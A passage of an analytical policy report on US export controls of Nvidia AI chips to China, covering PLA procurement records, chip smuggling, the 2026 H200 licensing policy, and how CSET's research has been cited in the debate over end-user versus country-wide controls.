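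Nvidia dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The company has an interest in the question, and the records suggest more than a few dozen. Nvidia is right, however, that the quantities are small compared with the 100,000 or more chips in the largest AI systems. Still, some military tasks need very few chips. In January 2024, for example, a cyber unit in Beijing sought four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

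### Universities and smuggled chips

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked mostly at civilian buyers. According to the group's summary of its September report (C4ADS, 2026), Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips were often a small part of a large order, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

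C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (July 2026) describes four procurements, but only one is an awarded contract that names restricted GPUs. In it, a state-owned institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. The other two contracts were awarded for networking equipment, storage and servers, and named no restricted GPUs.

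Several universities also work for the PLA. Tsinghua University won seven of the military AI contracts in CSET's 2023–2024 data, and WireScreen found that it awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026. A single university buying American chips and selling AI work to the PLA is what one would expect from CSET's 2022 argument about finished systems, but none of these records connects a particular chip to a particular military project. Adding such universities to the Entity List may not be enough either. A listed university with close PLA ties bought H200s in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

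C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These data are closer to proof of delivery than a contract is, but they do not show who ultimately used the chips. The organisation also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. If they do, the sales could fall under the 2023 control on Chinese-headquartered companies, but sellers would first have to identify the owners.

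The total amount smuggled is much larger than any of these collections. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power. A laboratory that wants 16 H100s needs a tiny fraction of this supply, so the country-wide control can delay such a purchase but is unlikely to prevent it. Shortages and higher prices are much more likely to hold back a company that wants to train a leading model, because it needs tens of thousands of chips.

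## How each side uses the research, and the dispute over H200 sales

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which BIS had kept from Chinese buyers since 2022. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, which until then had been the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

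The announcement partly undid the country-wide control and revived the argument over which buyers to restrict. Both sides could have quoted CSET's 2022 report, which expressed doubt that end-user controls would work but also warned against an embargo.

### What the licences require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of license applications for chips up to about the H200's level of performance. Applications for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, still face a presumption of denial.

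The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for transfers inside China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must send the chips to a laboratory in the United States for testing before exporting them to China. The US government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips arrive there from Taiwan.

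Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and shipments to China cannot exceed half of those to users in the United States. According to Tang and Tran, licensees must also identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Chinese purchaser must have procedures for screening its own customers, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release.

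Under the presumption of denial, BIS officers rarely had to decide whether a particular Chinese company was harmless. The H200 policy requires them to decide this again. In this respect it closely resembles the proposal in *Silicon Twist*, which combined a technical threshold with screening before export. But CSET made that proposal when almost nothing restricted GPU sales, so it would have tightened the rules, whereas the January rule loosened them. CSET's current researchers have argued against loosening them.

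The screening has not become easier. Tang and Tran call verification inside China "structurally very difficult" because buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide the real user. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that such verification is nearly impossible. An exporter cannot guarantee that a Chinese cloud provider checks who rents its servers, and cannot monitor what customers do with them.

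Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### Far fewer chips than expected

IAPS estimated that the rule would let Chinese customers buy about 890,000 GPUs. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

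By then, much of the restriction came from the Chinese government. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but China limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why.

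In early December 2026 the US government was willing to license H200s for some buyers in China, but it was tightening other export controls. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule on remote access also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

### Two H200s for a listed university

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2001 and tightened the restrictions in 2019. In October 2026 the university bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, or roughly $65,000 each, according to a procurement record that Reuters found and described in a report carried by AsiaOne. The seller was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known company.

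The purchase mainly tests the end-user control. The January policy allowed some Chinese companies to buy H200s but left the Entity List restrictions in place, so the university still needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse. It got the chips from a domestic reseller anyway, much as PLA buyers had done in 2020.

The record doesn't show where Shaanxi Bosuan got the chips, so it is unclear whether the country-wide control also failed. It did if someone smuggled the chips in, but if an approved buyer resold them, the licence conditions failed instead.

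In January the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts to rent access to servers with eight H200s each. This was months before the first licensed deliveries, so the suppliers were probably using smuggled chips or servers outside China. The university also rented A100s and A800s, but Chinese companies could have imported those legally before the bans.

The two purchased chips were for the university's management school, and none of this shows that they went into weapons research. An April contract is closer to the university's military work. In it, another of the university's institutes bought computing services requiring at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations.

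A smaller case is a clearer test of end-user controls. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a $22,000 contract that the centre, which BIS listed in 2021, awarded in June 2026. The contract included the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer that Nvidia can sell to ordinary customers in China because no country-wide control applies to it. The Entity List was therefore the only barrier to selling the centre that machine, and a supplier in Tianjin was willing to ignore it. The contract also covered RTX 5090 graphics cards, but the award notice does not specify whether they were the restricted version or the one Nvidia makes for China. The notice records only the award, so the goods may never have arrived.

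### Who cites CSET

CSET's researchers have made the most use of its procurement data. In an opinion article in The Hill on 3 December 2025, five days before Trump's announcement, Bresnick and McFaul argued that relaxing the controls would endanger national security, according to the summary in CSET's *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (2025). The summary refers to new evidence of the Chinese military "actively acquiring and using" American chips. That wording is too strong if the evidence is CSET's collection of requests for proposals. McFaul and Bresnick used the requests again in their April 2026 paper.

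*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, cites CSET's study of the PLA's AI "wish list" in support of stricter chip limits. Bresnick acknowledges that the controls are "porous" and that many military uses of computer vision don't need advanced chips. He recommends better enforcement and treating export controls as a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time. He does not mention CSET's 2022 warning about an embargo.

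In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP published a report on how China obtains chips, chipmaking machines and AI models. The committee wants country-wide controls on the most important machines, arguing that controls on particular companies become "unenforceable once a tool enters China". CSET made much the same argument about chips in 2022, but the committee does not cite CSET in any of the report's 72 notes.

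The committee also supports some end-user controls, including a bill that would write BIS's suspended rule on affiliates into law. For AI chips, it recommends mandatory licences and a limit on exports based on how many chips China can make itself, but not a total embargo.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has also supported both kinds of control. Its 2023 chapter *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* suggested that a single licensing system could improve the enforcement of controls on specific end users. The chapter's key findings and recommendations do not mention CSET. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole AI supply chain. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the report found that China was trying to evade US controls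 to get chips for its military. The AsiaOne story does not mention CSET.

Ryan Fedasiuk, *Silicon Twist*'s lead author, now favours a country-wide restriction on chipmaking machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), which he wrote with Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, recommends a country-wide presumption of denial for lithography machines, along with thresholds based on what a machine can do. Chinese chipmakers have bought large numbers of older machines and print each layer several times to make more advanced chips than the machines were designed for. Fedasiuk and Torres prefer thresholds partly because officials would no longer have to prove what a buyer intended.

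The lithography report is compatible with what Fedasiuk wrote in 2022 and is not evidence that he has changed his mind about chips. CSET's warning was about an embargo on AI chips, and its earliest papers had already recommended selling China most chips while refusing it the most important chipmaking machines.

Supporters of wider sales have used CSET's work even less. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a May 2025 commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), accepts that the government should keep AI chips out of Chinese military systems. But it calls cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease", because the companies would lose revenue they need for research and Chinese customers would turn to Huawei. ITIF does not mention that CSET had made a similar economic argument in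 *Silicon Twist*. Nor does it explain how to keep chips from the military while selling them to everyone else in China, which CSET's purchase records suggest would be very difficult.

Kessler defended the H200 rule by arguing that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that sales keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. Neither man cited CSET in these arguments as BIS and Reuters reported them.

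In these texts, only CSET's own researchers cite its work, and they do so to argue for stricter limits. IAPS, which shares their view of the H200, refers only to "scholars" who have documented PLA tenders. These texts are too few to show how often lobbyists or congressional staff use the research in private.

Press coverage was more even in 2022, with different outlets picking different halves of *Silicon Twist*. NicolasR's trade-press summary had the headline "Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report", while The Epoch Times concentrated on how the Chinese military was buying American chips. That headline could make CSET seem like an ally of the chip industry, and the Epoch Times article could suggest that it wanted to stop the sales altogether. CSET had proposed technical controls because it wanted neither an embargo nor a reliance on end-user controls.

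### Does the PLA rely on Nvidia?

Huang has said that China's military does not rely on Nvidia's chips, The New York Times reported. According to Bresnick, Huang has also repeatedly argued that the military is not interested in them. Bresnick responds that there is "robust evidence suggesting otherwise" and adds that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the Chinese military was "aggressively" seeking American chips.

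Procurement records show that PLA units have requested Nvidia chips by model number for years, which clearly refutes the claim that the PLA isn't interested in them. Whether the PLA relies on them is harder to establish, because that depends on how many it has, what it uses them for and how well it could manage with Huawei's. The records don't support Huang's claim that the PLA does not depend on Nvidia today, and the frequent requests for Nvidia models are some evidence against it, but he could still be right.

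Huang and Bresnick agree about Nvidia's conduct. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, according to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Bresnick sees no indication that American companies supply the PLA and thinks that third-party distributors probably do. If so, Nvidia's chips could reach the military even if the company follows the law.

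### Do country-wide controls leak less?

A common argument for country-wide controls is that restrictions on named users leak, which supports covering the whole country only if country-wide controls leak less. Country-wide controls do leak. The Select Committee's list of criminal cases includes the March 2026 indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China and using dummy servers to deceive auditors. In another case, warehouse workers put labels from a made-up brand on Nvidia chips and declared them as "adapters". Reuters has separately found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips.

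CSET's 2020 data can't be used to compare end-user and country-wide controls, because most of those purchases probably needed no licence. A fair test would compare, for similar buyers and chips, how many attempted purchases failed under each kind of control and how much more the successful ones cost.

Lithography comes closest to such a test. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped exports of the most advanced machines to anyone in China, and the committee notes that this policy has held. Restrictions on the older machines depended largely on the buyer. The Dutch manufacturer ASML made 26 per cent of its sales of those machines to Chinese customers in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2024. ASML makes both types, so the difference is good evidence that a country-wide control can work much better than a list of buyers.

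Export controls on lithography machines are weaker evidence about controls on chips, which are easier to smuggle. The most advanced machines cost at least $150 million each, only ASML makes them, and they are too large to hide in a shipment of other goods.

The best evidence on chips concerns total quantity. IAPS calculated that the maximum allowed H200 sales would increase China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. If that baseline includes smuggled chips, smuggling has replaced only a small part of what Chinese companies would buy legally. That would be a strong reason to prefer a country-wide control if the goal is to limit the computing power of large AI companies, though not if it is to keep a few chips from a military laboratory.

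### If the PLA gets chips anyway, why not sell them?

The opposite argument is that the controls have failed to stop the PLA, so American companies might as well take the revenue. Nvidia does not quite make this argument, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the PLA isn't interested in its chips.

The argument works only if the controls make little difference to how many chips the PLA gets or what it pays for them. In an analysis for WireScreen, Costello found failed tenders and military buyers who lowered their requirements, which suggests that the controls do make a difference. The congressional commission attributed China's "quite large" shortage of computing power mainly to the controls, according to 吳 (2026) in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Nvidia maintains that the controls have effectively shut it out of China's AI data-centre market.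 If that is even roughly true, they have greatly reduced the supply from which PLA suppliers can buy.

The university's purchase of two H200s shows only that a listed buyer could get a few chips. It doesn't show how long the university searched, how many chips it wanted or how much extra it paid. The price of $65,000 each would be more useful alongside the price ByteDance or Tencent paid for the same chip.

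Wider sales could still be worthwhile if they kept China dependent on American technology. Bresnick doubts they would, because Beijing will support its own chip industry whatever Washington does. He also thinks American chips help Chinese AI companies in the meantime. The H200 case largely supports his view. Washington allowed Chinese companies to buy the chip, which was better than anything China could make in quantity, but Beijing still limited how many they could import.

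ITIF's supporters could reply that the controls made Beijing so cautious. The H200 offer came after three years of restrictions, and Chinese officials had good reason to expect that a later administration might withdraw it. The episode suggests that lifting the controls now would not quickly restore China's earlier dependence on American chips, but it can't show how much Chinese companies would have bought if the United States had never restricted them.

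The economic case for selling may also have changed since 2022, when CSET warned that an embargo could be catastrophic for American chip companies. The Select Committee argues that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are now so scarce that each H200 made for China uses capacity that could have served American or allied customers. While that shortage lasts, Nvidia can probably replace much of its lost Chinese revenue by selling other chips elsewhere. If demand for AI chips fell, CSET's warning would become more relevant again.
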